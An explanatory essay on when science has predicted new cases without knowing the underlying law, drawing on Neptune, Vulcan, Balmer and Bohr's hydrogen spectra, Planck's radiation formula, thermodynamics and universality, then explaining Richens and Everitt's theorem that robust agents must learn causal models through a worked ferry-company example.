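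The calculation also relied on the Titius–Bode rule, which had no mechanism behind it. Nobody knew how far away the new planet was, and *Game of Orbits* (2018) describes how Le Verrier guessed that it would be twice as far out as Uranus. According to *Towards Strong AI* (2024), a paper on scientific creativity, Adams used the rule too. Le Verrier later adjusted the distance to about 36 astronomical units, but the true figure is 30, and his estimate of the planet's mass was about twice the true value.

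He still predicted the planet's direction correctly. Uranus had overtaken Neptune in the early 1820s. Before that, Neptune pulled it forwards, and afterwards Neptune held it back, so the date of the change showed roughly where the unknown planet was. The data constrained the planet's distance and mass much less tightly, because a heavy planet far away disturbs Uranus in much the same way as a lighter one closer in. Newton's law was correct for this problem, but the accuracy of each predicted quantity still depended on how well the observations constrained it.

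### A planet that does not exist

Le Verrier then turned to Mercury. Its elliptical orbit slowly rotates, so its perihelion, the point closest to the Sun, shifts over the centuries. *The Transits of Extrasolar Planets with Moons* (2011) gives the observed shift as 5,600 arcseconds (each 1/3,600 of a degree) a century and the Newtonian prediction as 5,557. Most of both figures comes from the slow wobble of the Earth's axis, which moves the point from which astronomers measure, and about 530 arcseconds come from the pull of the other planets. The 43-arcsecond difference between observation and prediction had no explanation.

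In 1859, Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet, or a belt of smaller bodies, between Mercury and the Sun. A French amateur, Edmond Lescarbault, soon reported seeing such a planet cross the Sun's disc, and the press named it Vulcan. According to *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022), Le Verrier estimated that it was 0.14 astronomical units from the Sun and had a seventeenth of Mercury's mass. A single body that light would have accounted for only a small part of the 43 arcseconds. Others also claimed sightings, and *Prehistory of Transit Searches* (2018) cites a list of real or supposed crossings by such bodies between 1761 and 1865. No one has confirmed that such a body exists, but Le Verrier still believed in his planet when he died in 1877.

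Albert Einstein solved the problem in 1915 with general relativity, his new theory of gravity. In that theory, even a planet alone with the Sun does not quite return to its starting point. In each orbit the perihelion moves forward by an angle of

6πGM ÷ [c²a(1 − ε²)]

where c is the speed of light and ε measures how elongated the ellipse is. For the Sun, GM/c² is 1.477 kilometres. For Mercury, a is 57.9 million kilometres and 1 − ε² is 0.958. The angle is therefore 27.8 ÷ 55.5 million, or 0.0000005 radians, which is about 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, and 415 × 0.1035 is 43. Einstein had no constant to adjust, and the same formula gives 8.6 arcseconds a century for Venus and 3.8 for the Earth, which astronomers have since confirmed.

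Le Verrier had reasoned the same way about Uranus and Mercury. *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence* (2014) notes that philosophers have argued over the two cases since the early twentieth century, and that Karl Popper described the Neptune hypothesis as an attempt to shelter Newton's theory from refutation. The attempt worked for Uranus because Newton's law is extremely accurate that far from the Sun. Einstein's formula gives Uranus an extra movement of only 0.002 arcseconds a century, far too little for anyone to have noticed. Mercury is fifty times closer to the Sun, and the effect that Newton's law leaves out is measurable there. But one needs Einstein's law to calculate where Newton's stops being accurate enough. Le Verrier had only Newton's law, its long list of successes, and his own recent success with the same method, so he had good reason to expect another planet.

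### Balmer's formula for hydrogen

When an electric current passes through thin hydrogen gas, the gas glows at a few sharply defined wavelengths, which physicists call spectral lines. The Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer found a formula for them in 1885. In ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), it is

wavelength = 3645.6 × k² ÷ (k² − 4)

with k = 3, 4, 5 and 6 for the four lines he started from. Balmer, in *Note on the Spectral Lines of Hydrogen*, reports that its largest error was one part in 40,000. For k = 7, the formula gives 3645.6 × 49/45 = 3969.65. Balmer knew of no such line, but a physicist friend, Eduard Hagenbach, told him that other people had already measured it, along with several more in the ultraviolet. The formula matched those closely as well, up to k = 11.

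Balmer's formula extended much further than Titius's, although Balmer also had no mechanism and had even fewer data. Part of the reason was visible in the fit. Titius needed three constants and an exception for Mercury to come within 5% of six distances, while Balmer matched four wavelengths almost perfectly with one measured constant and some small whole numbers. A match that close was very unlikely to be a coincidence, so physicists had reason to suspect a law behind the formula before anyone knew what the law was.

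Balmer was less successful when he guessed at other series of lines. He suggested replacing the 4 in his formula with n², for any whole number n, while keeping 3645.6. For n = 3, this puts the first line at 3645.6 × 16/7 = 8,333 ångströms. In 1908, Walther Ritz proposed a different generalisation:

1/wavelength = R × (1/n² − 1/k²), with R = 4/3645.6

The two formulas are identical for n = 2, so Balmer's lines could not distinguish them. For n = 3, Ritz's formula puts the first line at about 18,750 ångströms, and Friedrich Paschen soon found it there. Ritz did not have a model of the atom either, but he could predict the line because he knew the spectra of many other elements, in which Johannes Rydberg had found related patterns.

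### What Bohr added

Niels Bohr's model of 1913 describes hydrogen as a single electron of mass m and charge e circling a nucleus with the opposite charge. Bohr assumed that only some orbits are possible, those in which the electron's angular momentum, mvr, is a whole number n times h/2π. Here v is its speed, r is the radius of the orbit, and h is the constant from Max Planck's formula for the radiation of hot bodies. The electrical attraction keeps the electron in its orbit, so e²/r² = mv²/r. Together, the two equations give

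r = n²h² ÷ (4π²me²)

and the energy needed to remove the electron is e²/2r = 2π²me⁴ ÷ (n²h²). When an electron drops from orbit k to orbit n, it emits light whose frequency is the difference in energy divided by h:

frequency = (2π²me⁴/h³) × (1/n² − 1/k²)

This is Ritz's formula with the constant worked out from quantities that physicists had measured in unrelated experiments. Bohr (1913), in *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules*, calculated the constant as 3.1 × 10¹⁵ per second, compared with an observed value of 3.290 × 10¹⁵. He correctly attributed the 6% difference to errors in the measured values of e, m and h. Today's values give 3.290 × 10¹⁵.

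Bohr had to assume that an electron in a permitted orbit gives off no light, which contradicted the accepted theory of electricity. He also showed that his rule for the orbits was the only one of its general type that would lead to Balmer's formula. In that sense, the formula was part of the evidence he built the model on, and the model's prediction was the size of the constant. The physicist James Jeans remarked that the only justification so far for Bohr's assumptions was "the very weighty one of success".

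Bohr's model also gave the size of the atom, which Balmer's formula does not. Astronomers had seen 33 of Balmer's lines in the light of some stars and nebulae, while laboratory workers had seen only 12. In the model, an orbit's diameter grows with the square of the orbit's number. Orbit 33 is about 0.00012 millimetres across, roughly the distance between molecules in a gas at a pressure of 0.02 millimetres of mercury. Atoms that large can exist only in very thin gas, and it takes an enormous volume of such gas to give off enough light to see. Bohr therefore predicted that nobody would see the highest lines in the light from a vacuum tube.

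### Which element made the lines?

A more demanding test came from the star Zeta Puppis, in whose light Williamina Fleming of the Harvard College Observatory measured six unfamiliar lines in 1896. McEachern and Friedrich (2024), in *The Spectrum of He+ as a Proving Ground for Bohr's Model*, recount that the observatory's director, Edward Pickering, first attributed them to an unknown element and fitted them with this formula:

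wavelength = 4650 × k² ÷ (k² − 4) − 1032

The formula comes within about 5 ångströms of every line for k = 5 to 10. For k = 4, it gives 5,168 ångströms, but the next line is at 5,411. One reason is that Fleming's figure for the faintest line was 36 ångströms too low, and the formula fit that incorrect figure.

In 1897 Pickering found that Balmer's own formula matched the new lines if k could also be 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and so on, and he concluded that they came from hydrogen. Rydberg agreed, and used the pattern to predict a further hydrogen series, whose strongest line should be at about 4,687 ångströms. Astronomers had already seen a line almost exactly there in some stars. Bohr recalls in *The Theory of Spectra and Atomic Constitution* (1922) that physicists regarded this as a great triumph for Rydberg and stopped doubting that the lines came from hydrogen.

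They predicted the wavelength correctly but attributed the lines to the wrong element. The mistake didn't matter for predicting where the lines would appear in a star's spectrum, but it did matter for producing them. In 1912, Alfred Fowler obtained the lines in a tube containing hydrogen and helium but, according to Baily's *Early Atomic Models* (2012), not in one containing pure hydrogen. Removing the helium is an intervention, and Rydberg's formula wrongly predicted that the lines would remain.

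Bohr's model suggested another source. A helium atom that has lost one of its two electrons has a single electron circling a nucleus of charge 2e. This doubles the attraction, so e⁴ in the formula becomes 4e⁴, and

4 × (1/n² − 1/k²) = 1/(n/2)² − 1/(k/2)²

The half-numbers Pickering needed for hydrogen are whole numbers for helium. Evan Evans, of Ernest Rutherford's laboratory in Manchester, soon reported the line near 4,686 ångströms in pure helium.

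Fowler objected that the numbers did not quite agree. According to Bohr's formula, the constant for helium should be exactly 4 times the constant for hydrogen, but the measured wavelengths gave 91,153 ÷ 22,779 = 4.0016. The gap was far too large to be a measuring error. Bohr replied that he had treated the nucleus as fixed, whereas in fact the nucleus and the electron both circle their common centre of mass. To allow for this, one divides each constant by 1 + m/M, where M is the mass of the nucleus. A hydrogen nucleus weighs 1,836 times as much as an electron and a helium nucleus 7,294 times as much, so the ratio becomes

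4 × (1 + 1/1,836) ÷ (1 + 1/7,294) = 4 × 1.000545 ÷ 1.000137 = 4.0016

Fowler accepted this. The correction is impressive because Bohr calculated its size from the masses of the two nuclei, which were already known from other work, whereas anyone could have written 4.0016 into Rydberg's formula to match the measurements.

It also led to the new prediction that half of the helium lines in Pickering's series should fall almost on top of hydrogen's, but at slightly shorter wavelengths. For example, there should be a helium line at about 6,560.4 ångströms, next to the red hydrogen line at 6,563.0. Evans declared that the theory would be wrong if these lines were absent, then looked for them in 1914 and found them (Kragh, 2010, *The Early Reception of Bohr's Atomic Theory (1913-1915)*).

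Changing two numbers in Bohr's formula was enough to move from hydrogen to helium with one electron. But Fowler pointed out that the model did not explain the ordinary spectrum of helium, in which the atom still has both electrons. No refinement of the model solved that problem, which required a new theory, the quantum mechanics of the 1920s.

### The cases that histories leave out

Histories of physics mostly describe laws that survived, which makes it hard to say how often a proposed mechanism leads to correct predictions. Vulcan, a planet proposed to explain Mercury's orbit, is famous largely because Einstein later explained the orbit without it. Unsuccessful formulas are also forgotten. *La scala dell'energia* (2016) mentions a rival to Rydberg's formula that Heinrich Kayser and Carl Runge proposed around 1890. It had some success but is now a historical curiosity.

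A wrong mechanism could still fit the data well. Shortly before Bohr published his model of the atom, the mathematician John Nicholson explained unidentified lines from the Sun's corona and from nebulae with a mechanical model in which rings of electrons circle a nucleus. For the corona he proposed an element named protofluorine, with a nuclear charge of 5e. Bohr thought the theory had serious flaws, but he acknowledged that it reproduced the ratios between wavelengths with great accuracy and that this seemed a strong argument in its favour. Protofluorine does not exist, and physicists later traced the corona's lines to iron and other ordinary elements that have lost many of their electrons.

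Nicholson was partly right, since he had suggested before Bohr that an atom's angular momentum changes only in fixed steps. In 1912 his model also had definite parts, an equation for their motion and close agreement with measurements, which is what people usually ask of a mechanism. But protofluorine had no place among the known elements, and no one could put it in a tube to test it, as Evans did with helium.

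## When has physics predicted new cases without the underlying law?

Max Planck found a correct formula for the light emitted by hot bodies without having a mechanism to explain it. Twelve years later, Nicholson proposed an incorrect mechanism for the light of the Sun's corona.

### Planck's formula

A heated cavity with a small hole gives off radiation that depends on its temperature but not on the material of its walls. Physicists call this black-body radiation. In 1896, Wilhelm Wien proposed that its intensity at wavelength λ and absolute temperature T is

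E = Cλ⁻⁵ ÷ e^(c/λT)

where C and c are constants. The formula agreed with measurements at short wavelengths, and Planck believed that he had derived it from general principles. In 1899, as Nauenberg (2016), in *Max Planck and the birth of the quantum hypothesis*, recounts, he told the Berlin Academy that it must hold wherever the second law of thermodynamics does.

It failed within a year and a half. Heinrich Rubens and Felix Kurlbaum reflected the radiation off several surfaces of rock salt, which removed almost everything except wavelengths near 51.2 micrometres. *On the Heat-Radiation of Long Wave-Length Emitted by Black Bodies* (Rubens and Kurlbaum, 1901) compares their readings with five formulas, including one by Lord Rayleigh and one by Otto Lummer and Eugen Jahnke. The readings below are in millimetres on the instrument's scale, measured from the reading for a source at 20 °C. Every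 formula is scaled to match the observed reading of 132 at 1,000 °C.

| Source | Measured | Wien | Rayleigh | Lummer–Jahnke | Planck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −188 °C | −20.6 | −107.5 | −19 | −24.5 | −21.9 |
| 500 °C | 64.5 | 96 | 62.5 | 65.5 | 63.8 |
| 1,500 °C | 196.8 | 147.5 | 202 | 198 | 200 |

Rubens told Planck about the long-wave results on 7 October 1900, when he and his wife visited the Plancks at home. Planck had been studying how the entropy S of a small vibrating source depends on its energy U, and in particular the quantity R = 1 ÷ (d²S/dU²). Wien's law makes R proportional to U. The new data made it proportional to U² when the energy was large. Planck simply added a term of each kind and worked back to

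E = Cλ⁻⁵ ÷ (e^(c/λT) − 1)

Planck's formula differs from Wien's only in subtracting 1 from the exponential. At short wavelengths the exponential is so large that the 1 hardly matters. At 51.2 micrometres and 1,500 °C the exponential is only 1.17, so subtracting 1 makes the result nearly seven times larger. Planck (1900) presented the formula on 19 October in *On an Improvement of Wien's Equation for the Spectrum* and admitted to reaching it by trying "completely arbitrary expressions" for the entropy.

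The Lummer–Jahnke formula fitted the long-wave readings about as well as Planck's, which Rubens and Kurlbaum preferred because it was simpler. The two formulas diverge at short wavelengths. If both match at the wavelength where a body at 1,500 kelvin is brightest, the Lummer–Jahnke formula gives only about 15% as much green light as Planck's. Planck's formula is correct, and according to *Quantum effects in plasmas* (2026) it also agreed with later measurements at even longer wavelengths.

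Planck's guess had more support than the Titius–Bode rule. Measurements constrained it at both short and long wavelengths, so it only had to interpolate between them. Thermodynamics also restricted its form, because Wien had shown from general principles that black-body spectra at all temperatures have the same shape when plotted against λT. A measurement at 2 micrometres and 1,500 kelvin therefore also applies to 1.1 millimetres at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the faint microwave radiation that fills the sky. In 1990, measurements from the COBE satellite showed that this radiation follows Planck's curve extremely closely.

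Planck was still dissatisfied. In his Nobel lecture, *The Genesis and Present State of Development of the Quantum Theory* (1920), he said that even a perfectly accurate formula would have only "a strictly limited value" as a lucky interpolation. By 14 December 1900, he had a derivation. Ludwig Boltzmann had linked the entropy of a state to the number of ways in which it can come about. Planck assumed that a source vibrating at frequency ν holds its energy in equal units of size hν, and counted the ways to share P units among N sources:

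(N + P − 1)! ÷ [(N − 1)! P!]

Two sources, for instance, can share three units in four ways. Planck took the logarithm of the number of ways as the entropy and recovered the October formula.

The derivation didn't change the predicted spectrum, but it gave the two fitted constants a meaning. One is built from h and the other from h and Boltzmann's constant k, so Planck could calculate both h and k from radiation measurements. In *On the theory of the Energy Distribution Law of the Normal Spectrum*, Planck (1900) used k to calculate the charge of the electron as 4.69 × 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units. Earlier estimates ranged from 1.29 to 6.5 in the same units. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger later got 4.65 by counting alpha particles, and the modern value is 4.80. As with Balmer's formula and Bohr's model, the fitted formula was enough to predict the spectrum, but calculating other kinds of quantities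 required the theory behind it.

### Heat without molecules

Thermodynamics predicts what happens when someone heats, squeezes or cools a substance, without any account of what the substance is made of. In 1824, Sadi Carnot argued that the most work an engine can get from heat depends only on the temperatures it runs between, whatever substance drives it. He wrongly thought of heat as a fluid, caloric, that nothing creates or destroys. But Norton (2003), in *Causation as Folk Science*, notes that heat does behave like a conserved fluid as long as none of it turns into work, as when it flows along a metal bar.

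In 1849, the engineer James Thomson applied Carnot's principle to ice. Water expands as it freezes, so it can lift a weight. If pressure did not affect the freezing point, someone could repeatedly freeze water under a heavy load and melt the ice without the load, getting endless work with no difference in temperature. Carnot's principle rules this out, so Thomson concluded that pressure must lower the freezing point, by 0.0075 °C per atmosphere. Nobody had observed this effect. The next year, his brother William, later Lord Kelvin, compressed a mixture of ice and water and found a drop within about 3% of the calculated one. James had correctly predicted the result of an untried intervention using Carnot's principle, even though Carnot was wrong about what heat is.

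The ideal gas law is just as indifferent to what gases consist of. It relates the pressure P, volume V and absolute temperature T of n moles of gas by

PV = nRT

where R is the same constant for every gas. Heating a sealed flask from 300 to 360 kelvin raises the pressure by 20%, whether it holds helium or nitrogen. The law does fail when the gas is dense. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in 25 litres, it gives 0.998 bar, about half a per cent too high. In half a litre it gives 50 bar, while the true pressure is about 39.

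Johannes van der Waals published his corrected equation in 1873:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Here b is the volume that a mole of molecules makes unavailable, and a measures their attraction. With the values of a and b for carbon dioxide, the equation gives 40 bar in the half-litre flask. It also allows for condensation, whereas a gas that obeyed PV = nRT could never become a liquid.

Every gas has a critical temperature, above which no amount of pressure will liquefy it. Van der Waals pointed out that the constants a and b, which differ from gas to gas, drop out of his equation when each gas's pressure, volume and temperature are expressed as multiples of their values at its critical point. All gases should then follow a single curve, so measurements on one gas can be used to predict the behavior of another. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes used this rule to estimate that helium's critical temperature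 lay between 5 and 6 kelvin, before he became the first person to liquefy it, in 1908. The true value is 5.2 kelvin. He had a rough picture of molecules that take up space and attract each other, but nobody at the time knew what produced the attraction.

### Why different materials share the same numbers

Near the critical point, van der Waals's equation gives a wrong answer, and the right answer is the same for a wide range of materials. If someone seals a liquid and its vapour in a strong vessel and warms them, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapour denser, until at the critical temperature Tc they are indistinguishable. Just below that temperature, the difference in density is proportional to

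(1 − T/Tc)^β

Van der Waals's equation gives an exponent β of exactly 0.5, but the true value is about 0.326. Going from 1% to 0.1% below the critical temperature therefore shrinks the difference between the liquid and vapor densities by a factor of 2.1, rather than the 3.2 given by the equation. In 1945, Edward Guggenheim plotted the densities of eight substances, from neon to methane, and found that they fell on nearly the same curve, with an exponent of about one third.

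Magnets also have a critical temperature, at which they lose their magnetism. In magnets whose atoms can point only up or down along one axis, the magnetism fades with the same exponent of 0.326. The Ising model, an imaginary grid of arrows that each point up or down and tend to match their neighbours, has this exponent too. The grid describes carbon dioxide very poorly, but physicists can still use it to calculate carbon dioxide's exponent. They call this agreement universality.

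Not everything is universal. Magnets whose atoms can point in any direction have an exponent of about 0.37, and an Ising grid one layer thick has an exponent of 0.125. The critical temperature differs between substances, and is 304 kelvin for carbon dioxide and 647 for water. Predicting that temperature from scratch requires knowing the forces between the molecules.

Leo Kadanoff and Kenneth Wilson explained this pattern in the 1960s and early 1970s with a method called renormalization. Near the critical temperature, patches of matching arrows grow to many thousands of atoms across, so the behaviour of large blocks matters more than that of single atoms. A physicist can replace each block of 2 × 2 × 2 arrows with a single arrow pointing the way most of them do, then work out how strongly the new arrows affect one another. This gives another grid of arrows with slightly different settings,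 and the physicist can repeat the step.

Some settings grow with each step and others shrink. In three dimensions, the distance from the critical temperature triples each time, while the slowest-shrinking setting falls to about 56% of its previous size. After ten steps, each arrow stands for a block 1,024 atoms wide, and that shrinking setting is down to 0.3% of its original size, so two materials that began with different forces have almost the same description. The exponent depends on the growth rate of the growing settings, which is the same for both materials.

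### Calculating where a theory stops

A theory that describes behaviour at one scale and folds everything smaller into a few measured constants is called an effective theory. Le Verrier had no way to calculate from Newton's law where it would stop being accurate. With an effective theory, physicists can often do so, because they write it as the first term in a series of corrections. For a gas, the series begins

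PV = nRT × (1 + Bn/V + …)

For carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin, B is about −0.12 litres per mole. The first correction is therefore 0.5% in a 25-litre vessel and 24% in the half-litre flask. An engineer who has measured B can tell when the simple law is accurate enough without knowing what the molecules are like.

Enrico Fermi's 1933 theory of beta decay is accurate at low energies even though it omits the particle that carries the force. In beta decay, a neutron turns into a proton and emits two light particles, and Fermi treated all four as meeting at a point. In his theory, certain collisions become more likely as the energy rises, and their probability would exceed 100% at several hundred billion electronvolts. Physicists therefore knew that something new had to appear below that energy, but they could not tell from the theory what it would be. In 1983, experimenters at CERN found the missing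 particle, the W, which has a mass equivalent to 80 billion electronvolts. For a decay that releases a million electronvolts, leaving out the W causes an error of less than one part in a billion.

The calculated limit was only an upper bound, and the theory fails well before reaching it. Such estimates also assume that no undiscovered light particle is involved. But nobody could have made even an estimate like this for the Titius–Bode rule.

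### Known equations and unpredictable motion

Physicists sometimes know the equations and still can't predict the outcome. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. In 1989, the astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that the inner solar system is chaotic. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today grows to about 150 metres after 10 million years, but to about 150 million kilometres, the Earth's distance from the Sun, after 100 million years. Predicting another 10 million years ahead requires measuring the starting position ten times more precisely. Similar growth of errors limits weather forecasts.

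The equations are still useful. In 2009, Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau ran 2,501 simulations of the planets over five billion years, starting from positions that differed by less than a metre. In about 1% of them, Mercury's orbit became so elongated that it could hit Venus or the Sun. Nobody could have estimated that 1% from a record of past orbits, though the simulations do not show which future is ours.

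The motion of gas molecules is chaotic too, and after a few collisions nobody could predict where a particular molecule will go. The pressure on the walls is still predictable to a fraction of a per cent, because it averages over an enormous number of collisions. A model that tracked every molecule would need measurements that no one can make, and it would predict the pressure no more accurately than PV = nRT with its corrections.

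### Does physics contain causes?

None of the equations so far contains the word "cause". Russell (1912), in *On the Notion of Cause*, argued that philosophers should give the word up, because science does not look for laws of the form "same cause, same effect", as they imagined. If someone puts a penny in a ticket machine, an earthquake may upset the machine before the ticket comes out. To be certain of the effect, one has to include the surroundings in the cause, but the more one includes, the less likely the same cause is to happen again. For bodies attracting one another, Russell wrote, "there is merely a formula." Astronomers use differential equations to calculate the positions of the planets at any moment, earlier or later, from their positions and velocities at one moment. In this sense the future determines the past just as much as the past determines the future.

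Norton took the argument further in 2003 with a dilemma about the claim that nature obeys cause and effect. He argued that if the claim restricts what a science can contain, history is against it, because physicists have had to abandon one supposed requirement after another, including that causes cannot act at a distance and that they fix their effects with certainty. If the claim doesn't restrict science, it has no factual content.

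He added an example from Newton's own mechanics. A mass rests on top of a frictionless dome, shaped so that the outward force at distance r from the top is √r. Newton's law then requires

d²r/dt² = √r

In one solution the mass stays at the top forever, and in another it stays there until an arbitrary moment T and then slides off, with r = (t − T)⁴/144. Both satisfy the equation at every instant. Nothing sets the mass moving, and the theory gives no probability for when it will start. No real surface made of atoms could have exactly this shape, so the example concerns only what Newton's theory implies.

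Philosophers who define causes by interventions can accept much of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in Physics* cites Nancy Cartwright's argument that people need causal notions to tell effective strategies from ineffective ones, and James Woodward's proposal to ask what causal concepts are useful for. The gas law shows why an equation alone may not be enough. If someone raises a gas's absolute temperature by 20% in a sealed, rigid flask, the pressure also rises by 20%. If the gas is under a freely moving piston, the volume rises by 20% and the pressure stays the same. Both outcomes satisfy PV = nRT, so predicting which will happen requires knowing which quantities the apparatus holds fixed.

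Russell called a system practically isolated if nothing likely to happen elsewhere would noticeably change its behaviour for a certain period. An experimenter can intervene on such a system from outside and watch what follows, but nobody can do that to the universe as a whole, which is the case that worried Russell. Norton (2022), in *The Metaphysics of Causation*, moves some way towards this view and grants that he had oversimplified the second half of his dilemma. He accepts that calling a process causal can be useful if the label picks out the processes that people can manipulate, but he still denies that any general principle of causality lies underneath. Jovanović and Lazarević (2025) similarly doubt that the notion of cause would be senseless elsewhere if fundamental physics had no causes.

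This dispute matters less for prediction than its language suggests. Newton's equations hold for any arrangement of the planets, so an astronomer can calculate what would happen if something moved Jupiter by solving them again with its new position. The equations can serve as a causal model when combined with a statement of what the intervention changes. Russell's argument therefore shows that a generating principle need not mention causes, but it gives no reason to think that a formula fitted to past orbits would have worked as well.

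The principle need not be the deepest one either. Lange and Kording compare two true accounts of a broken vase. In one, the energy of the fall turns into stress that exceeds the material's toughness, and cracks spread through countless molecules. In the other, the cat knocked the vase off the shelf. Someone who wants to save the next vase needs to know about the cat, and a potter who wants to make a tougher vase needs to know about the cracks. The relation each person relies on has to stay the same when they change something, but neither needs to know what holds the atoms together.

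## Does reliable prediction under change provably require a causal model?

In the cases from physics, people sometimes needed the generating principle to predict something new and sometimes did not. These cases can't settle whether a causal model is required to predict well under every kind of change, because there might be another method that nobody tried. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that a causal model is required under certain conditions.

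The theorem concerns an agent, which here means anything that makes choices to achieve a goal, such as a firm, a doctor or a computer program. This includes forecasters, who choose a forecast and aim for accuracy. The agent's regret is how far its average result falls short of the best possible one. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, such as fixing it at 5, adding 2 to it or swapping yes for no. A mixture of interventions applies one of several at random, with known probabilities.

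Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent chooses optimally under every mixture of local interventions, someone who knows its goal can use its choices alone to work out the causal diagram and all the probabilities for the variables that influence how well it does.

### Reading a probability from a decision

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a ferry company decides each evening whether to sail the next day. Sailing in calm weather earns 10, sailing into a storm loses 10, and cancelling earns nothing, so the company should cancel whenever the probability of a storm is above one half. The weather is the same as at the station with the barometer: pressure is low on 20% of days, and storms follow on 70% of those days and 10% of the others. An observer knows the payoffs but not these probabilities, and sees only whether the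 company sails.

Suppose someone who can control the weather tells the company their plan. With probability q, they will force the pressure low and let the weather follow. Otherwise, they will prevent a storm. The probability of a storm is therefore 0.70 × q, and the company switches from sailing to cancelling when this reaches 0.5, at q = 0.714. By trying many values of q, the observer finds the switch at 0.714 and calculates 0.5 ÷ 0.714 = 0.70. This is P(storm | do(pressure low)), which the company never stated.

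Other mixtures reveal the rest. When storms are too rare to make the company cancel, the alternative has to be a forced storm.

| With probability q, someone | Otherwise, someone | Company's choice switches at q = | Storm probability this reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| forces the pressure low | prevents a storm | 0.714 | 0.70 |
| forces the pressure to normal | causes a storm | 0.556 | 0.10 |
| leaves the weather alone | causes a storm | 0.641 | 0.22 |
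| turns the barometer's needle to "low" | causes a storm | 0.641 | 0.22 |

Forcing the pressure up or down changes the probability of a storm, so pressure causes storms. Turning the barometer's needle leaves that probability unchanged. The observer can also work out that the pressure is low 20% of the time, because only that share gives the overall storm probability of 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.22.

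The general formula is just as simple. Let A be the advantage of sailing over cancelling under the intervention of interest, and B its advantage under the alternative. The advantage under the mixture is qA + (1 − q)B, a straight line in q that crosses zero at

q = B ÷ (B − A)

In the first row of the table, A is −4 and B is 10, which gives 10/14 = 0.714. The observer knows B from the payoffs, so they can calculate A from the switching point and then the probability from A. When there are more variables, the proof starts with the ones that affect the payoff directly and works back through their causes, one probability at a time.

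A company that had learned only the barometer rule would fail this test. It would check the dial each evening and cancel after low readings, because storms follow 60% of them. That policy is best as long as nobody touches the needle. But if someone set the needle to "low" every day, the company would never sail and earn nothing, when it could average 5.6 a day by always sailing.

Real companies don't choose perfectly. If this one's regret, meaning its shortfall from the best result, is up to 1 a day, it may switch at any storm probability from 0.45 to 0.55. The observer's estimate of the 0.70 could then fall anywhere from 0.64 to 0.78. If the regret is at most 0.5, the range narrows to 0.67 to 0.74. Richens and Everitt proved that the error generally grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. Weak causes can disappear from the recovered diagram, since an agent loses little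 by ignoring them. In 1,000 simulated problems with two hidden variables, the method still found the right causal direction about 90% of the time when the allowed regret was 30% of the difference between the two choices, compared with 50% for guessing.

Conversely, anyone with the causal model can calculate the best choice under any such intervention, and small errors in the model lead to proportionally small regret. The model also works for other goals that depend on the same variables. For example, an insurer who had extracted the ferry company's probabilities could use them to set premiums for fishing boats.

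### How much the assumptions matter

The theorem covers "almost all" problems, meaning that if someone drew the probabilities and payoffs at random from any smooth distribution, the chance of drawing an exception would be zero. In one exception, a variable affects the spread of an outcome but not its average, and the agent's payoff depends only on the average, so the agent can ignore the variable without lowering its payoff. The theorem also assumes that the best choice depends on the conditions. If a company's ferry could sail safely through any storm, the company would always sail, and no one could learn about the weather from its choices.

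Richens and Everitt also assumed that the agent's decisions do not affect the variables that determine its payoff. This assumption suits a ferry company, which cannot change the weather, but not a factory robot that moves and reshapes the things it works on. Ceriscioli and Mohan proved in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025) that the result also holds for agents like the robot.

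A more questionable assumption is that the agent knows which change has occurred. This is sometimes realistic. For example, a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment knows about the treatment. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, an essay on the proof, objects that real agents must detect changes through senses that are themselves part of the world. Richens and Everitt had argued that the assumption makes their conclusion stronger, because an agent that performs well without being told about a change could also perform well if told, by ignoring the information. That is correct, but often no agent could perform well without being told. If someone secretly turns the needle to "low", the ferry company sees the same reading as before a real storm, so it cannot cancel in one case and sail in the other. The company then cannot meet the theorem's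 condition, so the theorem does not apply to it.

The largest assumption is that the agent chooses well under every mixture of interventions on every relevant variable, including storms that someone causes or prevents at will. Real agents face far fewer changes. Suppose the ferry company only meets three situations: ordinary seasons, calm seasons in which the pressure is low on 5% of days, and days when someone has told it that the needle is stuck on "low". It can follow one rule and cancel when the dial reads low, unless the season is calm or the needle is stuck. This rule is the best policy in all three situations, and it contains no probabilities.

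An observer can learn very little about the weather from the rule. With the other figures unchanged, it is the best policy whether storms follow 58% of low-pressure days or 90%. If the company also had to choose correctly at every share of low-pressure days between 5% and 20%, it would have to start cancelling after low readings once the share passed 9.5%. An observer who knew that threshold and the other figures could work out the 0.70. An agent has to know more to cope with conditions that vary more finely. Richens and Everitt similarly expected that an agent robust to fewer changes would reveal some causal knowledge, but less than the full model.

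### Many goals instead of many changes

An agent may also need a model because its goals vary, even if its environment stays the same. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered an agent that sees the full state of its environment and follows instructions with up to n steps. The rules of the environment never change. The agent has a failure rate δ if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Someone can then recover the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

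√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ [(n − 1)(1 − δ)] )

The method again looks for a switching point. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 80% of the time. The robot must choose between two goals for 100 pushes, either that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. A competent robot chooses "more than k" when k is 60 and "at most k" when k is 95. It switches at 80, from which we can infer the probability of 0.8.

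For this door, the formula gives a maximum error of 0.057 for a perfect agent with goals of up to 101 steps. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate has the same maximum error if its goals run to 1,001 steps. But if an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking the door, the perfect agent's error could be as large as 0.0045, more than four times the true probability, so a very capable agent could still be badly wrong about accidents.

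Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent with only immediate goals does not need this kind of model. To open the door with its next action, the robot only has to know which action is most likely to work, and we can't tell from its choice how likely that action is to work.

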